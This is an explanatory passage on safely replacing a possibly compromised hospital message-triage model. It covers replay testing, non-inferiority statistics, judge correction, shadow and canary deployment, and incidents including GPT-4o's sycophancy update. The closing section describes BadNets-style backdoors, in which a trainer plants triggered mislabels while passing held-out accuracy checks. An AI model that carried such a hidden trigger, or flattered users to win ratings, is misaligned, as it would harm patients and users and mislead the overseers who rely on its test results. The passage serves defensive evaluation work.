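Language models are better compared over several runs of each version, since the new version may be more or less variable than the old. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) put 2,000 test questions to successive versions of two small open models, ten times each. For one pair, comparing a single run of each version missed 42% of the questions on which performance had reliably changed, and a quarter of the changes it flagged were noise. He estimates that three runs per question would bring reliability to 0.90 on a scale where 1 is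 perfect.

Batch size and rounding, which made answers vary in Thinking Machines' test, also affect comparisons. Wu and Xu (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, ran one set of weights on 500 prompts under different conditions. Processing a prompt alone instead of in a batch of 50 changed the first output token on 1% of prompts, and using one low-precision method for a central calculation changed it on 8%. The changes were concentrated on prompts where two tokens were almost equally likely, so they barely affected average scores. The hospital should therefore test R with the software, precision and batch sizes it will use in service, and examine borderline messages separately.

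### Replaying the hospital's messages

The hospital has an archive of real messages, so it doesn't need a generator. It can proceed as follows:

1. Sample past messages by task and risk. The sample should cover every clinic, language and kind of request, with extra messages from high-risk groups, such as patients who visited an emergency room within days of writing. The extra messages then count for less in the overall average, so that the result still reflects the legitimate workload.
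2. Restore the circumstances. Both models should see the medical record as it stood when the message arrived, because today's record may show that the patient turned out to have had a stroke.
3. Run every message through S and R at least three times.
4. Compare the answers at the level that matters to patients and staff.
5. Have doctors judge the disagreements without knowing which model gave which answer.
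6. Test the result against the non-inferiority margin, δ, that the hospital set in advance.

The hospital shouldn't use S's rankings to choose the high-risk groups in the first step, since S may have put the most important messages in the routine pile. The fourth step requires rules for what counts as a difference:

| Level | Difference to ignore | Difference to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Category | One run in three differs on a borderline message | One model always ranks the message "routine", the other always "emergency" |
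| Facts in the note | "Since Tuesday" or "for three days" | One note omits that the patient takes blood thinners |
| Action | A call today or a video visit today | A call today or an appointment next week |
| Format | A longer or shorter sentence | "Urgent", when the software accepts only the four agreed labels |

Doctors can skip the messages on which the models agree if the only aim is to compare their accuracy. When S and R give the same ranking, they are either both right or both wrong, so the message doesn't affect the difference between their scores. Doctors still need to review the random sample of agreements described earlier to find the errors the models share.

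Replay works best for single messages. A patient's second message often answers the reply to the first, and that reply depended on S's ranking. If R had answered faster, the patient might not have written again.

### Why "no difference found" is not enough

Suppose the hospital replays 10,000 messages and, to know the models' absolute accuracy as well, has doctors label all of them. Each model is right on 9,200, but not on the same ones:

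| | R right | R wrong |
|---|---|---|
| S right | 8,900 | 300 |
| S wrong | 300 | 500 |

The 300 messages at the top right are newly wrong answers, cases that S got right and R gets wrong. They cancel out the 300 newly right ones, so the measured difference is zero. The real difference over all the hospital's messages could be larger, because another sample would have given slightly different counts. When the two counts are equal, the standard error, which measures how much the difference varies from sample to sample, is:

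standard error = √(newly right + newly wrong) / messages = √600 / 10,000 = 0.245 percentage points

The measured difference minus 1.645 standard errors is a loss of 0.4 points, the largest loss still plausible at the 95% level. R passes if δ is 1 point.

With fewer messages, R can match S's score exactly and still fail:

| Messages | Newly right | Newly wrong | Largest plausible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
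| 100 | 3 | 3 | 4.0 points |
| 1,000 | 30 | 30 | 1.3 points |
| 10,000 | 300 | 300 | 0.4 points |

A conventional significance test would find no difference in any row. An operator who tests less is more likely to get that result, so it doesn't show that the models are equivalent. In a non-inferiority test, the replacement passes only if the data rule out a loss greater than δ. If R really is as accurate as S and 6% of answers change, the hospital needs about 3,700 messages for an 80% chance of passing.

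The overall score can also hide a serious loss on urgent messages. Only about 800 of the 10,000 will be urgent. If 24 of these are newly wrong and 24 newly right, the largest plausible loss is 1.4 points, which is above the margin. With 8,000 urgent messages a day, a loss that large would mean more than 110 extra patients ranked too low each day. So the sample needs extra high-risk messages, and urgent messages need their own test.

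### Newly wrong answers

At 100,000 messages a day, the rate in this example would produce 3,000 wrong answers to messages that the old model would have answered correctly. Researchers call these negative flips. According to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), they can cause unexpected behaviour in a system built around the old model.

*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) measures the rate as a share of the answers the old model got right, which here is 300 out of 9,200, or 3.3%. In one of the paper's examples, a Qwen model correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but its successor chose the howler monkey.

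A small change in the average can hide many such reversals. In Cacioli's experiment, Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 points higher than Llama 3, but it did reliably better on 11.0% of questions and reliably worse on 10.3%. It improved in economics, law and psychology and got worse in physics. For the Qwen pair, the average rose 2.8 points, with improvement on 15.3% of questions and deterioration on 12.7%, and performance fell in law. The evidence is weaker for Qwen because chance alone could have made that many questions get worse. Both pairs were small models, but Xu and Wu also found reliable losses behind a rising average in much stronger OpenAI models.

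Newly wrong answers can do more harm than the errors they replace, because staff have learned to watch for the old ones. Suppose the nurses know which kinds of message S gets wrong and catch 80% of those errors, but catch only 20% of errors on messages where S was reliable. With S, they miss 160 of its 800 errors. With R, they miss 340: 100 of the 500 errors that both models make and 240 of the 300 new ones. R is as accurate as S, yet more than twice as many errors reach patients. The hospital can reduce this harm by showing the nurses typical newly wrong answers before R goes into service.

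Engineers would like to predict which answers an update will make wrong, so that a person can check them. Sheng and Lu tested several possible warning signs on six updates of open models with 7 to 9 billion weights. On multiple-choice questions, the best sign was the new model's low confidence in its answer. Among questions that the old model was known to have answered correctly, a newly wrong answer had lower confidence than a still-correct one 82% to 85% of the time on their main test. But operators seldom know which answers the old model got right, and without that knowledge the figure fell to between 59% and 63%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. On harder mathematics and on programming, comparing the two versions' probabilities often helped more, but no sign worked best for every task and update.

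Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. In one case this raised accuracy by 1.8 points on a set of 164 programming tasks. In other cases it also discarded correct answers from the new model, which largely cancelled the benefit of the errors it prevented. The hospital can't send doubtful messages back to S, but it could send them to a nurse.

Most methods for preventing newly wrong answers have a similar drawback. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) lists training the new model to imitate the old one, combining several models, and keeping the old model and choosing between its answers and the new model's. These methods are sensible in an ordinary upgrade, but here the ones that rely on S carry the same risk as distillation. If the hospital instead corrects R with the doctors' labels, it should then test R on messages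 that were not used in the correction.

### Verint's migration in full

Verint's replacement of Claude 3 Haiku shows how a company carries out this kind of comparison under commercial pressure. The system answers questions from documents, mainly for call-centre staff. Casey and colleagues followed six steps:

1. Select models that have passed internal checks on bias, privacy, licensing, cost and regional availability.
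2. Drop any that struggle to produce the required output format.
3. On each test set, count how often each model answers "I don't know", and compare its correctness with the old model's.
4. Drop models that decline significantly more questions, respond significantly more slowly or are measurably less correct.
5. Check the style of the answers, improve the prompt if necessary and test again.
6. Choose from the remaining models a set that covers every region and kind of input, taking price and quality into account.

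They preferred "I don't know" to a confident wrong answer, but too many refusals would have made the service useless. The style check searched for phrases such as "according to", which the product's answers were supposed to avoid.

Their eleven candidates met with these outcomes:

| Candidate | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and 120B | Dropped at step 2 | Could not keep to the required format |
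| Amazon's Nova Micro and Nova Lite, Google's Gemma 3 27B | Dropped at step 4 | No confident gain in correctness |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Dropped at step 4 | Typical response took 1.7 to 1.9 seconds, against 1.1 to 1.2 for the old model |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, Nova Pro, Qwen3-235B | Passed but not chosen | Unavailable in some regions, and the first two were expensive |
| Nova 2 Lite | Chosen for work involving files | Cheaper than the other models that could process files |
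| Qwen3-32B | Chosen for everything else | Low price, and the only one available in every region |

Qwen3-32B also had trouble with the format at first, but adding examples to the prompt fixed it. Casey and colleagues also tested it with its reasoning mode on, but dropped that version because style faults rose from 2.1% to 7.5% of answers on the company's own test set.

Casey and colleagues estimated that Qwen3-32B's correctness on the company's questions was 9.8 percentage points higher than the old model's, with a 90% interval from 4.2 to 16.2. On HotpotQA, a public question set, the gain was 6.4 points, with an interval from 2.7 to 10.3. The share of "I don't know" answers to the company's questions fell from 11.7% to 3.2%. Responses were also nearly twice as fast.

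They then tried to improve the prompt for Nova 2 Lite in three ways. Writing the key instructions in capitals raised estimated correctness by 2.6 points on the company's questions and 1.7 on HotpotQA, but both intervals included zero. Amazon's automatic prompt optimiser lowered estimated correctness by 3.3 points on HotpotQA. Searching for better prompts by trial raised it by up to 8.0 points on the company's questions, but the model declined to answer more of them and did no better on HotpotQA. None of the new prompts was clearly better than the one written for Claude 3 Haiku.

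The study supports its main conclusion that the two chosen models were good enough, though all the tests were in English and the service is multilingual. It doesn't count newly wrong answers, so it can't show how many customers started getting bad answers to questions the old model had handled well.

In practice, the fourth step required candidates to be better than the old model, which is stricter than non-inferiority. Gemma's estimated correctness was slightly higher than the old model's on both test sets, and the lowest value in either interval was a loss of 4.75 points. Gemma would therefore have passed a non-inferiority test on correctness with a margin of 5 points. Whether it should have passed depends on how accurately Casey and colleagues measured correctness.

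### Correcting an imperfect judge

Three people graded 146 answers by hand, and a language model, Claude 4 Sonnet, judged the rest. Automatic judges make the repeated tests affordable, but they make mistakes, so Casey and colleagues compared each judge with the human grades to measure two rates. The true positive rate (TPR) is the chance that the judge approves a correct answer, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the chance that it approves a wrong one.

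One automatic measure scored how relevant an answer was to the question. On the company's test set, it approved 81.0% of correct answers and 81.2% of wrong ones, so it was useless for judging correctness. The best judge, which compared each answer with the full source documents, approved 90.5% of correct answers and 37.5% of wrong ones.

An operator can use these rates to estimate a model's true score. Let c be the share of its answers that are correct and q the share that the judge approves. The judge approves some correct answers and some wrong ones:

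q = c × TPR + (1 − c) × FPR

Solving for c gives:

c = (q − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

When we compare two models, the FPR in the numerator cancels, so the true gap is the judged gap divided by TPR − FPR. With Verint's rates, a judged gap of 5 points is a true gap of 5 / 0.53, or about 9.4 points. The judge makes the models look more alike than they are because it rejects some of the better model's correct answers and approves many of the worse model's wrong ones.

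Casey and colleagues instead estimated the chance that each answer was correct given the judge's verdict, assuming beforehand that right and wrong answers were equally likely. With the rates above, that chance is 71% for an approved answer and 13% for a rejected one, so a judged gap of 5 points becomes about 2.9. The assumption pulls every estimate towards 50%. For example, the judge would approve about 90.5% of answers from a model that was always right, but this method would estimate the model's accuracy at 65%.

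For Verint, which was looking for improvement, this erred on the side of caution, because the chosen models were probably further ahead of the old one than the published figures suggest. In a non-inferiority test, the same error would be dangerous, because a true loss of 5 points would look like 1.5. After correction, Gemma's possible loss of 4.75 points becomes about 16, so it would not have passed a 5-point margin after all.

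The corrected figures are uncertain too, because the two rates come from 54 hand-graded answers, only 14 of them wrong. The 90% interval for the FPR runs from 0.19 to 0.58. At the extremes of both rates, a judged gap of 5 points could mean a true gap of 6.5 to 20 points. An operator who wants a precise correction needs people to grade many wrong answers, and a good model produces few. Casey and colleagues had to abandon a third test set, SQuAD, for this reason. Disagreements between S and R are a good place to find wrong answers, since S and R can't both be right about the same ranking.

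The formula also assumes that the judge treats both models alike. Casey and colleagues considered this reasonable because their judge had access to reference answers. In the hospital, a judge that shares S's fault would approve S's low rankings and reject R's correct ones. Doctors should therefore measure the judge's error rates separately for each model and for urgent messages. They should also make the final decision on any disagreement that could delay urgent care.

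### Changing messages on purpose

Replay covers only messages that patients have already sent. Metamorphic testing extends it by altering those messages in ways that should have a known effect on the answer. Adding a typo shouldn't change a message's urgency, and adding "I can't catch my breath" should never lower it. If doctors have ranked the original message, nobody has to label the altered copies.

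Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad (2026), in *Alteron*, apply this to successive versions of a text classifier. Their tool works in four stages:

1. It alters labelled examples by fixed rules and saves the pairs, so that every version faces the same test.
2. It runs the old and new versions on the originals and the altered copies.
3. It keeps only the examples whose originals both versions classify correctly.
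4. It compares how often each version responds to the alteration as it should, and can block a release if the new version does much worse.

The third stage keeps ordinary errors on the originals from affecting the comparison. Hossain and colleagues tested ten kinds of alteration on a base model and three updates: one retrained, one distilled into a smaller model and one with compressed weights. In 81 comparisons they found 16 cases where the new version was less consistent, 11 of them serious enough to block a release. All 16 involved simple changes to spacing, capital letters or spelling. Distillation caused the most cases, and compression caused only one.

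In one case, retraining raised accuracy from 46% to 73%, but the share of answers that stayed the same when the researchers inserted extra spaces fell from 69% to 45%. These were small, older classifiers, so the rates don't carry over to today's large models. The hospital should still run such tests, since patients often type on phones while ill.

The altered messages that the nurses use to check their suspicions about S are also a metamorphic test. In this test, the nurses should keep the messages that S got wrong, which the third stage would exclude, because those may be the ones that show how S and R differ.

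### Testing whether two services run the same model

These results apply to R only while the supplier keeps serving the model the hospital tested. *One Token Is Enough* lists compressed weights, smaller models and older versions among the substitutes a provider might use. An older version is a particular danger if R comes from the same supplier as S, because the older version might be S.

If the hospital has R's weights, it can use the token-by-token check that Karvonen and colleagues devised. Otherwise, it can compare the service's answers with those from a trusted source, such as the developer's own service. Gao and colleagues introduced a method for this in 2025, model equality testing. It works on samples of text alone:

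1. Send the same prompts to both services and collect several answers to each.
2. Score the similarity of two answers by how many positions contain the same character or token.
3. Add the average similarity within each service's answers, and subtract twice the average similarity between the services.
4. Shuffle the answers between the two services at random many times, recalculating the result each time.
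5. Conclude that the models differ if the real result is larger than almost all the shuffled ones.

Suppose two answers from the same service match in 60% of positions on average, and two answers from different services match in 50%. The result is 0.6 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.2. If both services ran the same model, all three averages would be about equal and the result would be close to zero.

A test can be small. *KBF* (2026) describes one with 25 prompts, 10 answers per prompt from each side of the comparison, and 1,000 shuffles. *AgentProv* (2026) reports that Gao and colleagues' method flagged 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models as different from the reference.

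Newer tests need fewer answers from the service. The rank-based uniformity test, by Zhu and colleagues, takes one answer per prompt. Karvonen and colleagues explain that the tester also generates about 100 answers with a trusted copy of the model and ranks the service's answer among them by probability. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely. *AgentProv* notes that this test detected the substitutions Zhu and colleagues tried more reliably than Gao's test did. *API-TAIL* (October 2026) scores the service's answers directly with the trusted copy, so it doesn't need the 100 comparison answers. Both tests require the model's probabilities, so they don't work for closed models whose developers withhold them.

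None of these tests can decide whether R is a good replacement for S. R is a different model, so a sufficiently large test will always find a difference, but it won't show which model is better. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used Gao's method to expose resellers whose "GPT-5" differed from OpenAI's, warns that passing an equality test doesn't certify a service, because the test covers only the sampled prompts. *API-TAIL* also cites work showing that providers can fake the characteristic answers that some other tests use to identify a model.

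As in the earlier checks on S, the prompts should be real patient messages. On the day the hospital approves R, it should save several of R's answers to each of a few hundred messages, then send the same messages again every month, mixed in with ordinary traffic. R will fail a test with a 5% false-alarm rate about once every 20 months even if nothing has changed, so after a first failure the hospital should repeat the test with new messages. If R fails again, the hospital should treat it as a new model and repeat the replay.

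## From the 2000s: shadow deployment and canary release

Replay shows how R handles old messages under test conditions. Before R takes over, the hospital also needs to see how it handles today's messages at the speed they arrive, with R connected to the software staff use. Large web services developed two methods for this. In shadow deployment, the operator sends copies of live inputs to the replacement and records its outputs without using them. In canary release, the replacement serves a small share of live traffic before it serves the rest.

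Web companies needed these methods because they change their software often, in some cases 20 times a day. *Canarying Releases*, a chapter in one of Google's books on running large services, reports that new programs and settings trigger most of the company's incidents. Testing beforehand cannot catch every fault, because a test environment never matches the live service exactly. Any fault that testing misses will reach the whole service if the release goes everywhere at once.

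Canary release is named after the birds that miners took underground, which collapsed from dangerous gases before people did. In Google's worked example, a new version fails on 20% of the requests it handles. Sending it only 5% of traffic, rather than all of it, lowers the overall failure rate from 20% to 1%.

Davidovič and Beyer (2018), in *Canary Analysis Service*, describe a central system at Google that automatically analyses measurements during a change. The change may then proceed, be rolled back or wait for a person to decide. Davidovich and Chamley report in *Canary analysis* that the navigation company Waze estimates canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents.

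### Shadow deployment step by step

Shadow deployment applies the second stage of the Simplex replacement to a large service. In the hospital, it would work like this:

1. A patient's message arrives, and the portal sends it to S as usual.
2. A separate program sends R the same message, with the medical record as it stands at that moment. The portal doesn't wait for R, so a slow or crashed R cannot delay the patient.
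3. R ranks the message and writes its note. It can read the record but cannot change it, page a nurse or write to the patient.
4. The system stores both answers, the time each took, and the versions of the models and prompts.
5. Staff follow the current rankings, while reviewers compare the stored answers by the same rules as in replay.

Isolating R in the third step is the hardest part. Google warns that artificial test requests to a billing system could charge real customers' credit cards, and copied requests could do the same. In the hospital, a nurse might be paged twice about one patient.

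The two versions may also be connected in less obvious ways, such as through a shared cache, a store of recent results. The new version may find results there that the old one has just stored, and so look faster than it is. In the hospital, S's notes could reach R through the medical record, so the program has to copy the record for R before S writes anything.

### Silent trials

Hospitals call a shadow run of a medical model a silent trial. The model assesses current patients, and researchers later compare its output with the diagnoses or outcomes. Because clinicians don't see the output, it cannot hurt anyone or influence the clinical judgement used as the standard.

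The invented hospital would act on S's rankings but not on R's, so patients' outcomes can reveal S's misses but hide R's. Suppose S ranks a stroke as an emergency and R ranks it as routine. The patient gets help quickly and recovers, so R's ranking looks harmless. If the rankings are reversed, the patient arrives by ambulance and the outcome supports R. To find R's misses, doctors should read the messages that R ranked lower than S did, without seeing either ranking.

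A silent trial also cannot show how nurses will use R's notes, because they never see them.

### Conversations and agents

As in replay, a patient's later messages depend on how S ranked the earlier ones, so comparisons are fairest on the first message of each conversation.

The problem is greater for an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself. Suppose R could book appointments. In a shadow run it must not make real bookings, so after its first attempt the real calendar no longer reflects what R has tried to do. The hospital could reset R to the real state after every step and ask only for its next action, but that would test each decision without showing how errors build up. Or it could give R a simulated calendar that records its bookings. R could then finish the task, but the result would depend on how realistic the simulation was, for instance whether other patients ever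 took the slot first.

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, tested a shadow stage on a simulated robot arm that grasped, aligned and placed objects. They prepared new versions of its skills, some deliberately faulty. They ran these versions first in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and then in a shadow run in which the old version controlled the arm.

In each run of the experiment, the shadow stage revealed an average of 8 cases of unstable retrying and 17 cases of policy drift that the sandbox had missed. Policy drift here means behaviour that moves towards or past the limits in the robot's rules. The sandbox caught no retry faults, because they appeared only under live timing. It found 24 other cases of policy drift, 18 stalls and 6 weaknesses in recovery. The sandbox accounted for 60% of the detections and the shadow run for 40%.

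The "live" conditions were simulated, there were only five runs, and the researchers chose the faults, so the 40% does not apply to other systems. But a message sorter could have faults of the same kind. If R's software resends a request whenever an answer is slow, it may work perfectly in replay but overload the service on a busy Monday.

### Choosing who gets the canary

Once R has done well in the shadow run, the hospital can let it rank a small share of messages for real. It should assign patients to R, not individual messages, so that each patient stays with one model. A fixed formula can turn each patient's record number into a number from 0 to 99, and R ranks messages from patients who get 0 to 4.

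Without this rule, R might write a note on Monday that S reads on Tuesday, and the comparison would no longer separate their effects. Google similarly warns about two requests from one user going to different versions. Even with the rule, some mixing will remain, because if R sends nurses too many false alarms, S's patients will also wait longer.

The hospital should compare the two groups over the same days. Comparing this week with last week would confuse R's effect with that of a holiday or a flu outbreak. Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary*, guidance for a release tool that Netflix and Google built, recommends setting up a fresh copy of the old version alongside the canary, with the same amount of traffic. The two copies then differ only in version and settings.

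This comparison isn't enough when S is suspect, because R might beat S and still perform badly. The hospital also needs absolute limits, such as a maximum rate of missed urgent messages. Google recommends absolute limits even for ordinary releases, because a fault in something both versions share can make both worse.

### Which measures stop it

Google suggests using perhaps no more than a dozen measures, starting with those that most clearly reflect harm to users. If a measure often raises false alarms, operators begin to ignore the canary or turn it off. In Spinnaker, operators can mark a measure as critical, so that a bad result on it fails the canary at once, regardless of the other results.

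The hospital might use these:

| Measure | When the hospital knows | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| R gives no answer, or a label the software rejects | Within a minute | Sends the message to a nurse, and stops R if this keeps happening |
| Share of messages that R ranks as urgent | Within hours | Pauses R if the share is far from that in the shadow run |
| Nurses raise R's ranking after reading the message | Within hours | Compares the rate between clinics and languages |
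| Doctors confirm that R missed an urgent message | Hours to days | Stops R if misses reach a preset limit |
| A patient ranked "routine" goes to an emergency room | Days to weeks | Reviews every case |

The slowest measure determines how long a stage has to last. Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?* recommends a few hours to a day, but only to look for obvious harm, such as five times as many crashes. The hospital could find rejected labels in a few hours, but it needs at least a full week to judge medical quality, since weekend messages may differ from weekday ones.

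### How long a doubling takes to show

Suppose that S ranks an urgent message too low once in every 1,000 messages, and that R does so twice as often. If R receives 5% of traffic, it handles 5,000 messages a day. The hospital would then expect 10 such errors a day from R, compared with 5 if R were as good as S.

One day is too short to distinguish these reliably, because daily counts vary by chance. After two days, the expected totals are 10 and 20 misses. If the hospital stops R at 16 or more misses, it has a 5% chance of stopping an R that is no worse than S and an 84% chance of stopping one that misses twice as many.

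Smaller losses take much longer to detect. For about an 80% chance of noticing them, the hospital would need:

| Misses per 1,000 messages rise from 1 to | Days at 5% of traffic |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 6 |
| 1.1 | 128 |

These figures depend on the assumption that S's rate is known, which is reasonable while S handles the other 95,000 messages a day. With a comparison group of only 5,000 messages a day, as Spinnaker recommends, detecting the doubling would take about four days.

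The last row shows why the canary cannot replace the earlier tests. A 10% rise in misses would mean 10 more patients ranked too low every day once R handled everything, but with the canary at 5%, the hospital would need four months to notice the rise. A hidden behaviour that only rare messages trigger may not appear at all.

### When outcomes arrive late

The two-day figure holds only if the hospital learns of each miss immediately. If misses take up to a week to discover, the results for the first two days are complete only on the ninth day. By then R has handled 45,000 messages and, at the doubled rate, missed 45 more urgent ones than S would have. If the hospital instead pauses R after two days and waits for the results, the extra misses stop at 10.

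The hospital can also remove most of the delay. Of R's 5,000 messages a day, about 4,600 are not urgent. If nurses read all the messages R puts in the two lower levels within an hour or two, without seeing its ranking, they will catch most misses before they do harm. At one minute per message, this takes about ten shifts a day. The hospital could staff that for a week, but it could not staff the same check for all of its traffic.

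An operator can easily mistake missing outcomes for good ones. If the hospital counts yesterday's messages as successes because no patient has yet turned up in an emergency room, R will always look better than it is. Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, avoid this by counting only cases whose outcomes have arrived. Their scheme replaces outdated models in stages. The new model serves 20% of cases and then all of them, while the old model is scored in the background. If outcomes stop arriving and a time limit passes, the new model fails the stage.

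When outcomes arrived 800 cases late, the two canary stages took up 3,700 of the 6,390 cases in a full cycle, from the start of a change in the data to the new model's approval. Sadeghian and colleagues tested the scheme on 13 data streams. When retraining a model was counted as no worse than one wrong prediction, removing the canary improved the overall result on 11 of them.

That result counts every error equally, but in the hospital a missed stroke is far worse than a delayed improvement. It is still a useful warning against moving slowly, because every day that R spends at 5% leaves 95,000 messages with S, the suspect model.

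### Looking at the results every day

The hospital will want to check the count of misses daily, but an ordinary statistical test is designed for a single look. A two-sided test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in 20. If the hospital repeats the test after each equal batch of data and stops at the first alarm, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 14% with five batches and about 19% with ten. Sadeghian and colleagues acknowledge that their own interim checks raise the rate of false rollbacks.

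A sequential test allows for repeated looks. One kind measures how much better the doubled rate explains the results than the normal rate does. After n messages and k misses:

ratio = 2ᵏ / e^(n/1,000)

Each miss doubles the ratio, because a miss is twice as likely at the doubled rate. Every 1,000 messages divide it by e, about 2.7, because at the doubled rate they should have produced one more miss. The hospital stops R when the ratio reaches 20:

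| Messages so far | Expected misses at the normal rate | Expected misses at the doubled rate | Stop R at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5 | 10 | 12 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 20 | 19 |
| 15,000 | 15 | 30 | 26 |
| 35,000 | 35 | 70 | 55 |

If R is no worse than S, the ratio behaves like the money of a gambler who starts a fair game with 1 unit and cannot go into debt. The chance that the gambler ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%, however long the game lasts, so the hospital can check the ratio after every message without exceeding that chance of a false alarm. If the rate has doubled, the ratio reaches 20 after about two days on average.

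The test detects only large losses. At a miss rate below about 1.4 per 1,000, the ratio tends to fall, so the hospital could run the test for months without an alarm. The ratio would also rise if a flu outbreak made urgent messages harder for both models to recognise, so the hospital should check S's misses over the same days before attributing the rise to R.

Sadeghian and colleagues mention two other corrections. An alpha-spending plan divides the permitted 5% among looks scheduled in advance. A confidence sequence gives a range for the true difference that stays valid at every look.

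### Separate limits for different messages

Wu and Xu combine these methods into a four-stage scheme: an offline check, a shadow run, a canary and full promotion. Their rules, which they call a contract, set limits for each group of inputs and specify how the system responds when a result exceeds one. The system logs a minor breach. If the breach is more serious, it blocks promotion or sends the affected group to a safer configuration. For the worst breaches, it returns the service to the reference version.

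During the canary, the system summarises the results in a health score:

score = 1 − the largest value of (measured result / limit)

If R's misses are at half their limit and its slow answers are at nine-tenths of theirs, the score is 0.1. A negative score means at least one result is over its limit. Unlike in an average, a good result cannot make up for a bad one.

Each group of messages needs its own limits because an average can hide changes concentrated in a few inputs. In one of Wu and Xu's tests of lower precision, the first output token changed on 9 of the 39 prompts where the two leading tokens were closest, and on none of the other 461. Separate limits would also let the hospital respond to a problem in one group without stopping the whole canary. If R ranked only the messages in Spanish badly, Spanish-speaking nurses could take over those messages while the canary continued for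 the others.

Wu and Xu ran their experiments offline, so the shadow and canary stages of their scheme remain untested. The contract's final response also assumes that the operator trusts the reference version.

### CrowdStrike, July 2024

On July 19, 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows devices (The Hacker News, 2024). CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between a program on customers' computers and the files that defined what it should look for. The files could refer to 21 pieces of information, but the program supplied only 20.

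Earlier files and all 12 automated test cases accepted any value in the 21st position, so the program never read that position. One of the new files required a particular value there, so the program tried to read past the end of its list, and Windows crashed. A checking tool had approved the file on the mistaken assumption that the program would have 21 values to read.

The file was released without a canary stage. CrowdStrike (2024) explained in its first review that it had relied on the original tests, the checking tool and the success of earlier files. Those successes provided no evidence about the 21st position, just as thousands of ordinary messages provide none about a trigger they don't contain. A canary would probably have prevented most of the damage, because the fault appeared soon after a computer received the file. CrowdStrike has since introduced canary tests, after which it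 releases files to successively larger groups, with a waiting period after each.

### OpenAI, April 2025

OpenAI tested an update to GPT-4o on a small group of users before releasing it widely, but the results were misleading. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the offline tests generally looked good and the users who tried the model seemed to like it, although some expert testers felt that its behaviour was "slightly off". OpenAI released the update anyway and later called that decision wrong.

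No offline test measured sycophancy, and the live test used measures such as thumbs-up ratings, which OpenAI had also added to the training signals for the update. A model that learns to please users will do well on a test of whether it pleases them, so the live test was poorly suited to catching this fault. The hospital would make a similar mistake if it trained R to avoid corrections from nurses and then judged its safety by the number of corrections. R could reduce corrections by writing notes that made its rankings sound convincing.

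The release reached everyone on April 25, when ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It now lets doubts from hands-on testing block a release even when the numbers look good.

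### Anthropic, September 2025

In August and September 2025, faults in the systems that ran Anthropic's models lowered the quality of Claude's answers. One bug put Thai and Chinese characters into English answers. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* lists three faults: some requests went to the wrong servers, some outputs contained odd characters or broken code, and the system too often selected lower-quality responses. InfoQ (2025) reports that the faults affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour.

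The weak stage here was monitoring after release. Anthropic admitted that it had taken too long to notice the faults internally. Each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates, so users' complaints did not point to one cause. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public log of the incident, marks it as resolved on September 17, weeks after the first complaints.

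Something similar happened in the spring of 2026, when users complained for six weeks about the quality of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) traces the complaints to three unrelated product changes, each of which reached a different part of the traffic on its own schedule. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says the last of the problems was fixed by April 20.

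Google advises running only one canary at a time, because overlapping changes make it hard to tell which one caused a problem. The hospital should therefore leave the prompt, the portal and the nurses' procedures unchanged while it tests R. It should also record which version and server handled each message, so that it can trace a fault that affects only some messages.

### Rolling back when the old model is suspect

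In an ordinary release, the operator keeps the old version running and can send traffic back to it at any time. Blue/green deployment, for example, keeps two complete copies of the service, so the operator only has to redirect requests to go back. OpenAI could return to the earlier GPT-4o because it trusted that version.

The hospital can't go back to S, but it has two other places to send R's patients. One is its fallback of yes-or-no questions and human readers. Alenezi also lists rules, stored responses and simpler models as possible fallbacks. Whether staff can cope depends on how much traffic R has when it fails. If they have to read every message, at one minute each, they need:

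| R's share of traffic | Messages a day | Eight-hour shifts a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 2 |
| 5% | 5,000 | 10 |
| 25% | 25,000 | 52 |
| 100% | 100,000 | 208 |

At 5%, the hospital could manage with extra staff. At 25% or more, it probably needs a third model instead. That model should have passed the same tests as R, have a different lineage from both S and R, and run in shadow during the canary so that it is ready to take over. Even then, it could fail for the same reason as R if the fault is in a prompt they share.

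Changing models does not undo the rankings R has already made. An urgent message that R put in the routine pile will stay there after the switch, so staff have to reread all the unanswered messages R ranked, starting with the lowest-ranked. The switch can also fail. In the robot experiment, Qin and colleagues introduced disturbances after new versions had taken over, and rollback restored a safe working state in only about 80% of attempts.

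The hospital should rehearse the switch before routing the first patient to R. It should also check the settings of its release software, which may automatically restore the previous version when an alarm goes off. Otherwise, a brief slowdown at night could return S to service before anyone noticed.

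## From 2017: testing whether the hidden behaviour is gone

Replay, shadow runs and canaries can show that R does the ordinary work. They reveal much less about the second requirement, that R answers acceptably on every message in the trigger set T, because those messages may never arrive during the tests.

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) showed how easily ordinary tests miss hidden behaviour. It considers a customer who pays someone else to train a neural network and accepts the network only if it is accurate enough on labelled examples the customer has held back. A malicious trainer can meet this condition and still add training examples that carry a trigger and a wrong label. The network then learns to do the ordinary task, but also to give the wrong label when the trigger is present.

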